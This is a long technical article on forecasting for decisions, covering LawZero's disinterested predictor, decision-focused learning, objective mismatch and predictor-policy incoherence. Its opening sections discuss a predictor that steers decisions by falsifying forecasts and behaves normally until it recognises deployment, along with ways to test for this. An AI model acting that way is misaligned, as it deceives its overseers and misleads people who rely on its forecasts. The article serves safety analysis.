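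The forum essay *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* gives a reason to expect that a trained predictor might steer decisions to improve its score. A highly capable predictor has to choose which inputs to examine, which calculations to run first and when to stop, and training shapes all these choices to improve accuracy. The essay argues that if the predictor later becomes able to improve its score by influencing people or acquiring more computing power, the natural way for it to generalize is to use these abilities for the same objective. It could also work out that its forecasts affect events after deployment, even though they never did in training. The essay is a set of working notes, and its author isn't confident that this would happen.

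A commenter replies that gradient training should remove the tendency to steer decisions before it becomes dangerous. A predictor in which the tendency was only partly developed would sometimes mistake training for deployment and give a less accurate forecast in order to influence events. Training would penalize the error without rewarding the influence. The essay's author answers that a capable enough predictor would behave normally until it could recognize deployment, so training would have nothing to penalize. The commenter then asks why training should produce this particular hidden behavior, since a model that crashed or showed a picture of a paperclip on deployment would have fit the training data equally well.

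The commenter's reply is strongest when the training records include the action whose forecast is false. If a predictor's forecast for action A is too low and half the records show A, training corrects it. But when a developer retrains on the results of an argmax rule, training doesn't penalize forecasts that are too low for actions not taken. If a tendency to make such forecasts arose for some other reason, it could then survive, and these are the forecasts a predictor would have to falsify to steer decisions. The essay's argument also depends on how likely a predictor's learned methods for improving its forecasts are to generalize into methods for influencing events, which nobody has measured.

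### LawZero's case for a disinterested predictor

Bengio and colleagues argue that the training process can make dangerous steering very unlikely. Their predictor is trained to approximate the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would reach from a fixed dataset. Nothing in the training objective, the updates or the choice among saved versions may depend on what would happen if people used the predictor's answers. Training can still include questions about what would follow from an action or from releasing a forecast, but the answers are scored on how closely they match the Bayesian probabilities, regardless of whether the predicted consequences are desirable. LawZero's *By Not Desiring* presents this as a way to limit goal-directedness, which it treats as one of three aspects of agency that vary by degree, along with intelligence and the available means of acting.

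The formal version of the condition uses relabelings of the future that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Let $\sigma$ be such a relabeling, and let $T(Q\to Q')$ be the probability that one training step turns predictor $Q$ into predictor $Q'$. The condition is

$$T(Q\to Q')=T(\sigma Q\to\sigma Q')$$

Training must therefore treat futures that differ only by such a relabeling in the same way. For example, a number might move up or down by 1 at each step, with the predictor's forecast affecting the chance of each direction. If swapping up and down leaves the prior unchanged, a predictor with this symmetry can't pull the number toward 5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally toward −5. It could still pull the number toward zero, which is its own mirror image. Requiring symmetry of the training process is weaker than requiring it of the predictor, since a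 particular trained predictor may have asymmetric errors.

The safety argument then compares predictors that have about the same training loss. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any such group before training, and $C$ the largest factor by which training increases that share within a group. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it with LawZero's guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. Adding up the groups gives

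$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor})\;\le\;C\,R$$

If one predictor in a billion is dangerous at the start and training multiplies that share by at most a million, then at most one in a thousand is dangerous after training. Bengio and colleagues expect the initial share, $R$, to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. They expect the multiplier, $C$, to be limited because training never rewards a predictor for causing harm.

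The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If each of these errors occurred in 1% of predictors, independently of the others, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. But a neural network uses the same parameters for all its forecasts, so a single flaw could cause every error. If 1% of predictors had such a flaw, the share would be 1%. The paper says that its theorem doesn't assume independence and that the 1% figure is only illustrative. It also says that its estimate of rarity can fail if harmful errors line up with changes that barely affect the training loss.

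Neither $C$ nor $R$ can be calculated in practice. The theorem requires only that $C$ be finite, so $C$ could be as large as $1/R$, in which case the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. Such a search could disprove a claim that $R$ is small by finding many of them, but it couldn't prove the claim.

The argument also depends on the ideal Bayesian predictor being safe with the guardrail over a whole series of answers. Approving each answer separately doesn't establish this, because many small increases in risk can add up. The argument further requires that the data contain enough information to recognize the danger and that nobody chose the data to produce a harmful result. The paper specifies how the predictor should distinguish facts from people's claims, but it doesn't provide a finished algorithm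 for preparing the data and reports no experiments. It leaves open how the ban on rewarding consequences relates to the formal symmetry condition, and says that compliance is hard to test from a predictor's behavior.

Bengio and colleagues discuss the objection that a model's answers may not reveal everything it represents internally. In their design, the predictor gives explanations in ordinary language and is trained to keep the probabilities of the stated reasons consistent. They concede that this only partly solves the problem, because a hidden process could still give coherent explanations while distorting the forecasts that matter for safety. They argue that such a process would need many coordinated errors, an argument that again depends on $C$ and $R$ being small.

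One false forecast can be enough to steer an argmax rule. In the example with A and B, understating A is enough, so the argument that coordinated errors are rare gives little protection against a single high-stakes decision. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from isolated mistakes. The training condition is the useful part of their proposal against this simpler kind of steering, because it removes the reward for getting B chosen.

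Developers would have to maintain that condition across successive versions. The proposal allows them to add outcomes observed after deployment to the dataset for the next training run, which doesn't by itself reward steering. But a developer who kept whichever version scored best in deployment would be selecting predictors for the consequences of their forecasts.

### Testing a language-model forecaster for steering

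Hudson's experiments and those of Krueger and colleagues used small models in artificial settings, so their results don't measure how often language-model forecasters steer. Ordinary accuracy tests don't measure this either. In Bansal and colleagues' test on machine learning experiments, for example, the researchers ran every proposed change, so the forecasts didn't affect which results counted. Good forecasts under those conditions are evidence of ability, but a model could forecast differently if its forecasts determined which change the researchers ran.

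A more direct test would ask a model for forecasts of the same actions under two sets of instructions. The first would say that researchers will run and score every action, and the second that they will run and score only the action with the best forecast. Researchers would run every action in both cases, so they could also check the forecasts for actions that would not have been chosen. Steering would appear as lower forecasts for good but unpredictable actions under the second set of instructions. A general loss of accuracy would be weaker evidence, since the change in instructions could cause it in other ways. The test would detect only steering that depends on the instructions. To find steering learned through selection or live rewards, researchers would have to compare predictors trained with and without them.

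## Training the predictor for the quality of the decision

Hudson's small predictors learned to steer because training accounted for how their forecasts affected the decision, while still scoring them on accuracy. A developer can also deliberately train a predictor this way but score it on the quality of the resulting decision. Researchers call this decision-focused learning, and they developed it because a more accurate forecast can lead to a worse decision.

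For example, a driver chooses between two routes that actually take 10 and 11 minutes.

| Forecast times | Squared error | Route chosen | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.8 and 10.6 | 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8 | Second | 1 |
| 5 and 16 | 25 + 25 = 50 | First | 0 |

Perfect forecasts would always give the best decision, but trained predictors make errors. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues explain in *Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) that many large errors leave the choice unchanged, while a small one can reverse it. Training for accuracy does not distinguish errors that change the decision from errors that don't.

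Training for good decisions instead of accurate forecasts matters most when the predictor is too simple to fit the data. Suppose a driver chooses between two routes. The first always takes 15 minutes, and the second takes 10 in light traffic, 14 in moderate traffic and 26 in heavy traffic. If the predictor can only fit a straight line to the second route's times, it minimizes squared error by forecasting 8.7, 16.7 and 24.7. The driver then takes the first route in moderate traffic, although the second is a minute faster. Forecasts of 10, 13 and 16 also lie on a straight line. Their squared error is more than nine times as large, but they lead the driver to the faster route in all three conditions.

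### Decision regret

Let $c$ be the list of true costs, $\hat c$ the forecast costs, and $w$ a decision, such as a list of the roads to take. The total cost of the decision is $c^\top w$. Write $w^*(\hat c)$ for the decision with the lowest forecast cost, which is the argmax rule's choice if utility is minus the cost. The decision regret is the extra cost of acting on the forecast instead of the truth:

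$$\ell_{\text{SPO}}(\hat c,c)=c^\top w^*(\hat c)-c^\top w^*(c)$$

*Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) introduced this as a training loss, called the SPO loss after the paper's title. Multiplying every forecast by the same positive number doesn't change the loss, because the order of the options stays the same.

Because the SPO loss depends on the argmax rule's choice, its gradient is almost always zero. In the first row of the table above, if the second forecast rises from 10.6 to 10.7, the driver still takes the second route and loses a minute. Once that forecast passes 10.8, the driver switches routes and the regret drops to zero.

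The same happens in larger problems. Many planning problems are linear programs, which minimize a linear function under linear constraints. Mandi and colleagues explain that such a problem always has a best solution at one of finitely many corners of the allowed region. A small change in the forecasts almost never moves the solution to a different corner.

### Two ways to get a useful gradient

Elmachtoub and Grigas replace the regret with a surrogate loss, SPO+, that is never lower than the regret and has a useful slope. The derivation takes two steps. Since $w^*(\hat c)$ has the lowest forecast cost, $\hat c^\top w^*(\hat c)\le \hat c^\top w^*(c)$. Adding and subtracting $2\hat c^\top w^*(\hat c)$ then gives

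$$\ell_{\text{SPO}}(\hat c,c)\;\le\;\max_w\,(c-2\hat c)^\top w+2\hat c^\top w^*(c)-c^\top w^*(c)$$

The right side is the SPO+ loss. It is convex in the forecasts, so gradient methods can't get stuck in a false low point when the predictor is linear. For the two routes, it simplifies to

$$\max\{0,\;1+2(\hat c_1-\hat c_2)\}$$

Forecasts of 10.8 and 10.6 have an SPO+ loss of 1.4. Gradient descent lowers the first forecast and raises the second at the same rate until they reach 10.45 and 10.95, where the loss is zero. Forecasts of 5 and 16 also have zero loss, as do the true times.

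With unlimited data and a flexible enough predictor, minimizing the SPO+ loss also minimizes the regret if the costs have a continuous distribution that is symmetric around its mean and only one decision is best for that mean. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Grigas, 2021) bounds how much regret can remain when the SPO+ loss is close to its minimum.

Without those conditions, a forecast that leads to a bad choice can minimize the surrogate loss just as well as one that leads to a good choice. In one of Elmachtoub and Grigas's examples, option A gains 2 or 0 with equal probability, and option B loses 1 when A gains 2 and gains 1 when A gains 0. The average gain is 1 for A and 0 for B. But forecasting gains of 0.25 for A and 0.5 for B, which leads to choosing B, also minimizes the average SPO+ loss.

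The other remedy is to smooth the optimizer during training, for example with softmax choice, so that the choice shifts gradually as the forecasts change. With $\lambda=5$ and forecasts of 10.8 and 10.6, the driver takes the second route 73% of the time. Raising the second forecast now reduces the expected regret at a rate of about 0.98 per minute. With $\lambda=100$, the choice is almost the same as under the argmax rule, but the rate falls to about 0.0000002, which is too small to learn from.

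Mandi and colleagues describe other smoothing methods, such as adding a quadratic penalty to the optimizer's objective or averaging the decisions over random changes to the forecasts. The developer can return to the exact optimizer after training.

Training can still be unstable, because the decision loss is flat in some regions and changes sharply in others. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) therefore combines the gradients of the prediction loss and the decision loss at first, then reduces the influence of the prediction loss as training proceeds.

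### Comparisons with accuracy training

Elmachtoub and Grigas tested linear predictors on routes across a grid with 40 roads. When the true costs were close to linear in the available features, predictors trained with least squares did about as well as those trained with SPO+, and slightly better when the data were noisy. SPO+ did better as the costs became more nonlinear. With 5,000 training records, random forests trained only for accuracy did about as well as linear predictors trained with SPO+. Using a more flexible model can therefore be an alternative to changing the loss.

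Mandi and colleagues compared accuracy training with ten decision-focused methods on a wider set of problems.

| Problem | How accuracy training compared |
|---|---|
| Routes on a grid, costs linear in the features | Lowest regret of all the methods |
| Routes on a grid, costs strongly nonlinear | Worse than nine of the ten decision-focused methods |
| Routes across maps from the game *Warcraft II*, with costs forecast from images | Worse than all eight decision-focused methods tested |
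| Investment portfolios | Better than four decision-focused methods, but slightly worse than SPO+ in most settings |
| Scheduling jobs to reduce energy costs | Better than two decision-focused methods that learn to rank solutions, but worse than six others |

On the *Warcraft* maps, accuracy training fell further behind as the maps grew. A larger map has more places where a forecast error of the same size can change the path. The four methods that did badly on portfolios were designed for linear constraints, but the portfolio problem has a quadratic limit on risk.

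No decision-focused method was best on every problem. Decision-focused training also takes longer than training for accuracy, because the optimizer has to solve the decision problem repeatedly. On the scheduling problem, several methods took almost 100 times as long, but methods that mostly reused stored solutions were much faster.

A theoretical result in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) fits this pattern. Decision-focused training does better when no setting of the model matches the truth. When some setting does match it and there is enough data, ordinary estimation gives lower regret across a broad class of problems. This is probably because ordinary estimation learns from the size of every error, while decision-focused training uses only what affects the choice.

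*Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) also found that training for accuracy sometimes did best. It tested predictors after changing the constraints on the decision, and those trained for squared error had the lowest regret on the shortest-path and portfolio problems.

### A field trial in India

The strongest evidence from outside simulations comes from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Many of the women stop listening, and health workers can phone only a few of them each week. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses whom to call.

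For each mother, a neural network forecasts the probability that she will listen next week with and without a call, both if she is listening now and if she isn't. The system converts these four probabilities into a priority score called the Whittle index, and the mothers with the highest scores get the calls. The index is the smallest bonus for not calling a mother that would make calling and not calling equally attractive, taking later weeks into account.

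The trial randomly divided 9,000 mothers into three equal groups. One group got no calls. In each of the other two, health workers called 300 mothers a week for six weeks. The two networks had the same design, but the researchers trained one to fit past listening records and the other to improve the estimated results of the calls. The outcome was the net fall in the number of mothers listening, summed over the weeks.

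| Group | Listening losses prevented | Share of the 1,765 losses without calls |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-trained network | 181 | 10% |
| Decision-focused network | 560 | 31% |

The two groups got the same number of calls, so the result supports using a decision-focused predictor to choose whom to call. *Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Maternal and Child Health* (Verma, Mate and colleagues, 2023) attributes the gain to the network better separating mothers to call from mothers to leave alone, and to its focus on the mothers who matter most to that decision.

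But this was one trial, and the 2026 chapter gives no significance test for the difference between the two networks. In an earlier seven-week trial with 23,003 mothers, calls guided by an accuracy-trained predictor reduced listening losses by 32% compared with no calls. The trials aren't directly comparable, but the earlier result suggests that the 10% figure may understate what accuracy training can achieve. A later study found that mothers whom the decision-focused system selected for calls were more likely than mothers who weren't called to report still taking calcium pills after giving birth, but it didn't test which kind of training is better.

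### World models that only get values right

Robot planners face a similar problem when they use a world model. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) coined the term "objective mismatch" for training a model to fit recorded transitions and then using it to earn reward. A model that fits the records better doesn't necessarily produce a better controller. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) point out that an inaccurate model can be good enough if the agent never acts in ways that expose the model's errors. They instead train the model and the policy together on a single objective, a lower bound on the expected reward in the real environment.

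Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, survey the solutions that researchers have proposed. One is to require the model to be right only about values. Let $v(s)$ be the value of state $s$, $r$ the next reward, $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ the weight on later rewards. For a policy $\pi$, the Bellman operator computes

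$$(\mathcal T_\pi v)(s)=\mathbb E_\pi\big[r+\gamma\,v(s')\mid s\big]$$

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls a model value-equivalent if it gives the same result as the real environment for every policy and value function in chosen sets. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10 with equal probability. A model that always predicts a third state worth 5 gets the action's value right, even though the action never leads to that state. If the task changes so that the third state is worth 8 and the other two keep their values, the model overestimates the action by 3.

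A small model can meet this requirement even if it can't describe the whole environment. But as the sets of policies and value functions grow, fewer models meet it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that eventually only the true model qualifies.

MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and Atari games, is the best-known example. Its model predicts rewards, values and policies along a sequence of actions, and training compares these predictions with targets. The predicted states have no targets, so they don't have to resemble the board or the screen. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that, under a mild smoothness condition, minimizing a version of MuZero's loss also makes the model's values correct for the policy that collected the data.

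This guarantee doesn't cover every plan that a search might evaluate. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) explains that planning is guaranteed to be optimal only if the model's value estimates are correct for all deterministic policies. A search that evaluates policies very different from the one that collected the data can still find plans whose estimated values are too high.

*DT²* (2026) instead trains a model to rank a given set of candidate policies correctly. Decision-focused methods usually need a gradient through the optimizer, which can limit how complex the models and policies can be, but this method places few restrictions on either. It suits a developer who will choose from a known list, but the training doesn't cover new policies invented by a search.

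*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that objective mismatch is often acceptable when an agent has a single task but becomes critical when the environment changes.

### When only the chosen action's outcome is known

Calculating the regret for the two routes requires both travel times. A traffic service may record them, and an investor can look up the returns on stocks they didn't buy. Most decision-focused methods assume that the outcome of every option can be known in this way. But the fruit grower never learns how well heaters would have worked on a night when the sprinklers were used.

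Hu, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Linear Optimization with Bandit Feedback*, study training when the records contain only the cost of the decision taken. The second term of the regret, $c^\top w^*(c)$, doesn't depend on the forecasts, so training can ignore it and minimize the average cost of the predictor's choices. A standard way to estimate that cost uses the records in which the past decision maker took the same action. If record $i$ contains action $w_i$ and cost $y_i$, and that action had probability $q_i$, the estimate is

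$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\mathbf 1\{w^*(\hat c_i)=w_i\}}{q_i}\,y_i$$

Suppose drivers took the second route at random on 5% of 1,000 trips. For a predictor that always chooses that route, the estimate of its decision quality depends on only about 50 trips, each with a weight of 20. If traffic was light on those trips by luck, training can favor that predictor, another case of the optimizer's curse. Hu and colleagues prove bounds on the regret for this kind of training, even when the predictor can't match the truth, but it still needs adequate coverage.

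The calls to mothers raise the same problem, because no one can observe how the same mother would behave both with and without a call. The researchers therefore trained the decision-focused network on estimates, based on past records, of how well its choices of whom to call would have worked. One dataset in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) covers 7,668 mothers over seven weeks, and only 20% of them received at least one call.

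Some decisions reveal more than a single total. For example, a driver can time each road on the route taken, but not the roads on other routes. *Decision-Focused On-Policy Learning for Contextual Linear Optimization with Partial Feedback* (2026) covers this intermediate case, called semi-bandit feedback, and the case where only the total is known. Its predictor learns from the results of its own decisions, so it has to explore.

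A developer who can choose which data to collect also has to consider how the data will affect the decision. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, argues that collecting data wherever the forecasts are most uncertain isn't well suited to improving decisions. If one route takes 10 minutes and another takes between 50 and 70, narrowing the second range won't change the choice. *Decision-Focused Sequential Experimental Design* (2026) develops data collection methods that take the decision into account.

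### What the forecasts lose

Training for the decision can make the forecasts useless for anything else. For example, if a new road opens with a known travel time of 8 minutes, a driver with forecasts of 5 and 16 minutes for the old routes takes the first one, which actually takes 10 minutes, and loses 2 minutes. A driver with the forecasts of 10.8 and 10.6 minutes, which led to the wrong choice between the old routes, takes the new road, which is the fastest.

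A change in the utility function can cause the same problem. When the fruit grower's heaters cost 20, sprinklers had the higher expected utility, by 77 to 74.8. A decision-focused predictor could have put the heaters' expected utility at 60 without affecting the choice. If the price of heaters falls to 15, that figure rises to 65, and the grower keeps using sprinklers. With accurate forecasts, the figure would be 79.8, so the grower loses an average of $2,800 a night by not using heaters. A developer with an accurate predictor only has to change the utility formula, but a decision-focused predictor may need retraining.

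The forecasts are also harder to audit. If a route forecast to take 5 minutes takes 10, the predictor may have failed, or it may have done what its training rewarded. An auditor would have to check whether another route would have been faster, which is impossible if no one recorded the other times. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* describes existing decision-focused methods as black boxes because they don't show why regret falls during training. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) argues that linear predictors trained on the SPO loss remain interpretable. People can see how each feature affects such a forecast, but the forecast may still be inaccurate.

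Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest combining the SPO loss with squared error to avoid strange forecasts. Perfect forecasts minimize both, so the two losses conflict only when the predictor can't fit the data. A developer could also train a second predictor for accuracy and show people its forecasts.

Decision-focused training also favors forecasts because of their consequences, which the training condition in LawZero's proposal forbids. Like rewarding a forecaster in utility, this training depends on the developer's measure of what is better. Suppose the faster route passes a school, and the loss counts only travel time. A driver might gladly take a detour that adds one minute to avoid the school, but the forecasts of 5 and 16 minutes make the detour look 11 minutes longer.

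When a predictor is trained on a complete set of old records, its forecasts affect only a simulated choice and can't change the recorded costs. Training on live results can also reward a forecast for effects on people that don't come through the decision. In the Covid example, a health agency might score a predictor by how few people fall ill. An exaggerated forecast that frightened people into staying at home would then score better than an accurate one, even if the policymakers made the same decision.

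## Repeated decisions and what forecasts assume about later choices

When one decision leads to others, the forecast for the current action depends on how the later choices will be made. The forecast could assume the choices that people in the training data usually made, or the choices that the argmax rule will make. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) treats forecasting under these two assumptions as separate questions. Even a perfect forecast under the first assumption can mislead a system that will make the later choices itself.

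Suppose the action "stay" yields 3, while "enter" leads to a second choice between a branch worth 10 and a branch worth nothing. People in the data took the branch worth 10 20% of the time.

| Who chooses at the fork | Forecast for "stay" | Forecast for "enter" | Action the rule takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the data | 3 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | Stay |
| The argmax rule | 3 | 10 | Enter |

A predictor trained on the records gives the forecasts in the first row, so the rule chooses staying. The forecast of 2 for entering is accurate, because people who entered did get 2 on average. But at the fork, the predictor would have forecast 10 for the good branch and 0 for the other, and the rule would have chosen the good one. Staying therefore yields 7 less than entering would have. More records of the same people wouldn't help, because they would only confirm the forecast of 2.

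### One step of policy improvement

Although the rule misses the best action here, it still does at least as well as the people in the data. Let $\beta$ be the policy those people followed. Write $V^\beta(s)$ for the expected total utility of following $\beta$ from situation $s$, and $Q^\beta(s,a)$ for that of taking action $a$ first and then following $\beta$. The argmax rule takes

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a Q^\beta(s,a)$$

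Since $V^\beta(s)$ is an average of the values $Q^\beta(s,a)$, it can't exceed the highest of them. Letting the rule make one choice and people make the rest is therefore at least as good as letting people make them all. The same comparison at the next decision shows that letting the rule make two choices is at least as good as letting it make one. Continuing in this way gives

$$V^\beta(s)\;\le\;Q^\beta(s,\pi(s))\;\le\;\dots\;\le\;V^\pi(s)$$

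The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this the policy improvement theorem. Applying the argmax rule once to accurate forecasts of existing behavior is one step of policy improvement. If people in the example enter half the time, they get 2.5 on average. Following the rule gets 3, and the best policy would get 10.

### Repeating the step

A developer can run the rule, retrain the predictor on the new behavior and apply the rule again. This loop is called policy iteration. With finitely many situations and actions and exact forecasts, it reaches the best policy after finitely many rounds, because there are only finitely many policies and each round improves on the last until none is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits this result to Ronald Howard's work of 1960 and a later book by Martin Puterman. The loop is a form of reinforcement learning, even though each round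 trains the predictor only for accuracy.

The example needs two rounds, but after the first round the rule always stays, so the new records contain nothing about the fork and, without exploration, the rule is locked in. If the system instead chooses at random in 5% of its decisions, it enters 2.5% of the time and takes the good branch on 97.5% of those visits. The forecast for "enter" based on the new records is then 9.75. If the predictor also uses 500 older visits by people and weights every visit equally, about 75 new visits, or 3,000 decisions, are needed before that forecast exceeds 3.

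Exploration alone doesn't guarantee success if the developer improves the rule before the forecasts reflect how the current rule behaves. Oliviers and Vinnicombe (2026), in *Exploring Starts Are Not Enough*, studied an algorithm that averages the results of its own past runs and always follows the current argmax rule after the first action. A run could start with any action in any situation. In their example, moving earns 1 and staying earns nothing in each of three situations. Yet in 99.6% of simulations from one set of initial estimates, the algorithm settled on estimates that made the two actions look equally good.

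They had chosen the starting probabilities to produce this failure. Actions with fewer past trials got larger updates, so whenever the system found the best policy, the estimates for staying caught up with those for moving. Dividing each update by the probability of trying that action in that situation restores convergence under stated conditions. Wang and Ross (2020) had already proved convergence in *On the Convergence of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm* for problems where the best policy never returns to the same situation within a run.

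### Predictor-policy incoherence

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) named the problem in the fork example "predictor-policy incoherence". This problem makes a system too cautious, because the system avoids strategies that need several good choices in a row.

They studied systems that ask a predictor what a successful agent would do, as when a developer prompts a model with a winning result and lets it generate the moves. If $p(a\mid s)$ is how often agents in the data take action $a$, and $R=1$ means success, the system takes $a$ with probability

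$$p(a\mid s,R=1)\;\propto\;p(a\mid s)\,P(R=1\mid s,a)$$

This choice is softer than argmax, but $P(R=1\mid s,a)$ still assumes that agents in the data make the later choices.

Their example is a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. The training data come from players who choose at random. They win 25% of the time after a first diamond and 50% after a first heart, so the argmax rule starts with a heart and wins half its games. The softer rule starts with a diamond a third of the time and then always plays the other two diamonds. The formula gives the softer rule's progress if the developer keeps retraining the predictor on all the games that rule plays.

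| Player | Chance of starting with a diamond | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 37.5% |
| Softer rule, before retraining | 1/3 | 66.7% |
| After one retraining | 1/2 | 75.0% |
| After two | 2/3 | 83.3% |
| After three | 4/5 | 90.0% |

Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges to an optimal policy if the original players had some chance of taking every action in every situation. The proof covers finite problems of fixed length and assumes a perfect predictor.

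They tested retraining on tic-tac-toe with a small model trained on all 255,168 possible games. When they prompted it to win against a random opponent, it scored 0.71 on average going first, counting a draw as half a win. After two rounds of training on its own games, it scored 0.83. Its score going second rose from 0.62 to 0.68, although it had gone first in all the added games. But the measure of incoherence for the first player fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. The theory predicts a decline only in the limit, so this rise doesn't contradict it. Retraining helped, but the test doesn't show that lower incoherence was the reason.

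Karwowski and Douglas later proved that no round of retraining lowers the expected return. They also found that, when actions have predictable effects, $n$ rounds of conditioning on success are equivalent to conditioning the original predictor once on a reward $n$ times as large. In the card game, this means asking what the random players would have done if the same cards had won $n$ times in a row. Retraining therefore has the same effect as selecting more strongly for high forecasts. The equivalence can fail when the environment is random.

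On 140 randomly generated problems, all small enough to solve exactly, incoherence fell as return rose over four rounds. The correlation between return and lower incoherence averaged 0.98. Karwowski and Douglas leave tests on trained sequence models to future work.

### Auto-suggestive delusions

Forecasts based on other people's behavior can also be too optimistic if those people knew something that the records leave out. In another example from Douglas and colleagues, an expert trader can tell whether a stock will rise or fall, and always buys or sells accordingly. The records show only the trades and the profits. A predictor trained on these records forecasts a profit after either buying or selling. If rises and falls are equally likely, a system that acts on these forecasts but lacks the trader's information loses money half the time.

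Zhang and colleagues described this problem in 2020 for systems that learn by imitation. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) formally explains such delusions, in which a system mistakes its own actions for evidence about the task. The expert's purchase is evidence that the stock will rise, but the system's own purchase is not. Similarly, a language model that guesses a paper's author is called Maxwell may then treat the name in its own text as evidence and repeat it with more confidence. The remedy is to treat the system's own actions as interventions, as in $P(y\mid do(a))$, which requires a causal model or suitable training. If the records contain everything relevant that the experts knew, conditioning on actions doesn't cause delusions.

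Douglas and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a 15-switch padlock. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, but the model could learn only the ten settings that never changed. It therefore forecast that the lock would open once it had set the other five switches, because the lock had always opened for the experts. Training the model on its own attempts, labeled with the actual outcomes, reduced the KL divergence between its forecasts and the true chances of opening the lock from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still lacked the other five settings.

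A related problem occurs when language-model agents build on their own errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that 20% to 48% of failures on three agent benchmarks resembled this pattern. The researchers classified the failures by hand and acknowledge that judging individual steps is subjective.

### Forecasting the system's own choices

A designer could instead have the predictor forecast the system's own later choices. The theoretical version of this is Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI, which is an idealized agent that plans over all possible sequences of actions. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that Self-AIXI predicts its own future behavior instead of searching over those sequences. It learns these predictions from its past actions and takes the action with the highest predicted value. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary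 Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this to people, who make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

Self-prediction doesn't guarantee good decisions either. According to *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), the original proof that Self-AIXI becomes optimal relied on unjustified assumptions. The paper proposes adding random exploration. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that for any fixed number of planning steps, there is an environment in which a self-predicting agent never converges to the best long-run plan.

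If the predictor keeps learning between decisions, its current forecasts should also match the average of the forecasts it expects to make after learning more. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) found that approximate models often violate this condition, which can change what data they choose to collect.

### Stopping after one step

One step of improvement over random play is often enough to find the best policy. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, computed exact values for 155 games and puzzles in which actions have predictable effects. In 104 of them, the best policy was to take the action with the highest value, assuming all later moves would be random. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, found the best policy in 80 of those 104, but in only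 15 of the other 51.

When the data are fixed, stopping after one step can even work better than continuing. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) compared three methods on records from simulated robots. All three used a KL penalty to stay near the recorded behavior. Higher scores are better.

| Robot and source of the records | One step | Several full steps | Many small steps |
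|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, moderately skilled policy | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Walker, moderately skilled policy | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Hopper, moderately skilled policy | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| Half-cheetah, random actions | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| Hopper, random actions | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

After the first step, the predictor has to forecast the results of behavior that isn't in the records. Each new policy also favors actions that the predictor overrates. Reusing the same data carries those errors into the next round and spreads them to earlier situations. Further steps helped most when the recorded behavior was poor. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) argues that they are also useful when a good plan has to combine parts of different records.

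Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) found in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* that dividing a large step into four smaller ones raised the average score over nine tasks from 41.9 to 79.9 at moderately large total step sizes. But the system made its forecasts as if the first of the four policies would make the later choices, and didn't make new forecasts for each policy.

Stopping early may also keep a system from starting long plans that its designer doesn't want. Douglas and colleagues suggest using incoherence deliberately to limit what a system can do. Suppose a ten-step plan gives a reward of 1,000,000 if completed, people in the data take each required step 10% of the time, and the system can stop at any point for a reward of 3. The forecast reward for taking the first step is 0.001, so the system stops. But if someone else has already taken the first four steps, the forecast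 for the fifth is 10, and the system completes the plan. Each round of retraining on accurate data about the system's own choices lets it begin one step earlier, so after four rounds it would start the plan by itself.

Freezing the predictor's parameters doesn't necessarily prevent further improvement. In *Large Language Models Can Implement Policy Iteration*, Brooks, Walls and colleagues (2022) improved a frozen language model's performance by adding the results of its own trials to its prompt. A designer who wants only one step of improvement therefore has to freeze the parameters and keep such results out of the predictor's input.

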